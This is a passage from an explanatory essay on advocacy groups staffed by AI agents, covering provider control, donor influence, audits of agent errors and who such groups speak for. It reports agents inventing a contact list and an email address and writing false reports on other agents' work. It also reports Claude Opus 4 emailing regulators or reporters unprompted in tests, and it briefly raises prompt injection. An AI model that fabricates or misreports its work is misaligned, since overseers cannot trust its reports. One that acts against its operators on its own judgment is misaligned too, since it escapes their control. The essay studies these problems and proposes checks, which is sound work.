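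Providers can also change what the AI staff will do. When Fable 5 returned, it had a new safety filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often and passed them to an older model. Anthropic also required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, which helps it investigate misuse but could worry a group whose agents handle victims' names.

A funder or director could redirect the agents more quietly. Suppose the main donor to the benefits group wants a contract with the agency. The donor persuades the one director who controls the agents' instructions to add a line telling them to accept "insufficient evidence" as a written reason. Every agent applies the new rule without objecting, and the nightly count of unexplained refusals falls by half. An outsider might do something similar through prompt injection, and the same attack could work on every copy of a model.

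Human staff are vulnerable in other ways. Governments can arrest them, threaten their families or bribe them, but stopping all of them at once is hard. In 2021 Belarus arrested Ales Bialiatski, the founder of the human rights group Viasna, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison. His colleagues who had left the country kept publishing lists of political prisoners.

Staff can also resist their own leaders. In 2016, current and former employees of the Wounded Warrior Project, an American veterans' charity, told reporters about lavish spending on travel and conferences. The board then dismissed the charity's top two executives. If a donor asked a human-run benefits group to change its count, a researcher might resign and tell a newspaper why.

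AI agents sometimes refuse improper instructions, and a few have tried to report them. In tests Anthropic described in 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes emailed regulators or reporters about apparent fraud when instructed to act boldly. But an operator can block an agent's email or replace the model. An agent could also misread an innocent transaction and falsely accuse someone, so few organizations would want to rely on this protection.

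Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the risk of a sudden shutdown because the developer cannot withdraw a copy that a group has on its own computers. The Human Rights Foundation considers such models essential for activists in dictatorships and says the latest ones are good enough for their work. It also offers activists models inside a "trusted execution environment", a protected part of a cloud computer whose contents the operator cannot read. This keeps conversations private, but the operator can still turn the computer off.

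Running a model locally creates other problems. Police can seize the computers, and the group has to pay for the equipment and protect it from hackers. The model also still reflects its developer's choices. Some Chinese open-weight models avoid questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or repeat the government's position, which would be a serious problem for a group that investigates China.

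The group can best protect itself by spreading control. It could keep a tested local model as a backup, give copies of its evidence to organizations in other countries, and require two directors to approve any change to the agents' instructions. A public record of those changes would also make the donor's new position easier to spot, but all of these safeguards depend on people who would object.

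### Mistakes, false reports and who would notice them

In 2025, one of the AI Village agents invented a list of 93 people to invite, and all four agents then spent four days looking for it, although several humans told them it had never existed. Another agent made up an email address for thanking donors, and a third wrote incorrect reports about what the other agents were doing.

The more capable agents of 2026 made subtler errors. During that year's fundraiser, according to Tekofsky, Gemini 3.1 Pro made a note to avoid message board threads where agents were only talking in circles. When it later condensed its memory, the note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". If the benefits group's agents distorted a note the same way, a reminder to recheck one office's figures might become a finding that the office had falsified them.

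Suppose, with invented figures, that the group's agents handle 1,000 tasks a month and falsely report that they did 100 of them properly. If a volunteer checks a random 5 percent of the tasks and recognizes every false report in that sample, the chance of finding at least one in the first month is over 99 percent. If the agents made only 10 false reports, the chance would fall to about 40 percent. More reliable agents would do less damage, but the volunteer would take longer, on average, to find the first false report.

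The benefits agency would point out false accusations, since each one helps discredit the count, but it has no reason to report errors that make the count too low. If the agents skipped half of the decisions and recorded them as proper, neither the agency nor a casual reader would complain. Rejected applicants might notice that their own cases were missing, but only if they knew about the website.

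A second AI model could repeat the count, preferably without seeing the first model's answers, because agents can adopt each other's errors. In the search for the invented contact list, the other agents accepted one agent's claim and saved it in their own memories. Independent models can still fail at the same task. At the 2026 event, three agents from different companies looked at a coat hanger through a camera and confidently gave three different wrong answers. Their disagreement would have alerted a reviewer, but the same wrong answer from all three would not have.

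People therefore have to check some of the AI agents' work against the original documents. To catch cases the agents missed, a volunteer should sample from all the agency's decisions, not only those the agents flagged. The group could also pay an outside auditor, or offer a reward to anyone who finds an error, including the agency's staff.

### For whom the organization speaks

Even if the count is accurate, the agency's director can fairly ask who asked these agents to speak for benefits applicants. Suppose writing proper reasons would add two weeks to the average wait for a decision. An applicant with no income might prefer a quick answer, while one planning an appeal might prefer the reasons. The agents can estimate how many applicants want each, but nobody has authorized them to choose on the applicants' behalf.

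The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people can push a failing organization to improve by leaving it or by complaining. Union members can do both, and they can also vote out their leaders. Rejected applicants cannot leave a group they never joined, and if the group has a rich donor and needs none of their money or time, it can ignore their complaints. This freedom to ignore applicants also weakens the group's leverage, because an official who suspects that they disagree with the group has less to fear from opposing it.

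Many respected charities have the same defect. The Children's Defense Fund does not hold elections among children, and groups that defend prisoners or people with dementia often have no voting members. Requiring every advocate to have a membership would leave some of the most vulnerable people without an advocate. The political scientist Laura Montanaro has argued that self-appointed representatives can be democratically legitimate if they speak for people whom elected institutions neglect and those people have some way to approve or reject what the representatives do in their name.

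The American charity Autism Speaks shows how people outside an organization can demand a say in it. The grandparents of an autistic child founded it, and for its first ten years it had no openly autistic board members. Autistic adults protested that it portrayed autism as a tragedy and spoke about them without consulting them. In 2015 it appointed two autistic people to its board, and the following year it removed the search for a cure from its mission statement. Critics still thought it had changed too little. Autistic critics had influence partly because they had formed their own groups, which could tell donors and reporters that Autism Speaks did not represent them.

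This reply therefore only partly defends human-run charities, and AI staff make the problem somewhat worse. Human employees may meet clients, hear their objections and take their side against a director. An AI-staffed organization could interview far more applicants, in any language and at any hour, but its director could still disregard the answers. The organization could also claim to represent thousands of groups at once without any of them noticing.

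The benefits group could claim only to report violations of the law, which requires no mandate from applicants. If it wants to propose how long people should wait for written reasons, it could invite applicants to join a panel with the power to stop a campaign. Those applicants would help govern the organization, so it would no longer be memberless. Some clients, such as people with advanced dementia, could not sit on the panel. Relatives or a court-appointed guardian could speak for them, but these representatives may have interests of their own, and someone would still have to visit the clients to find out how they were being treated.
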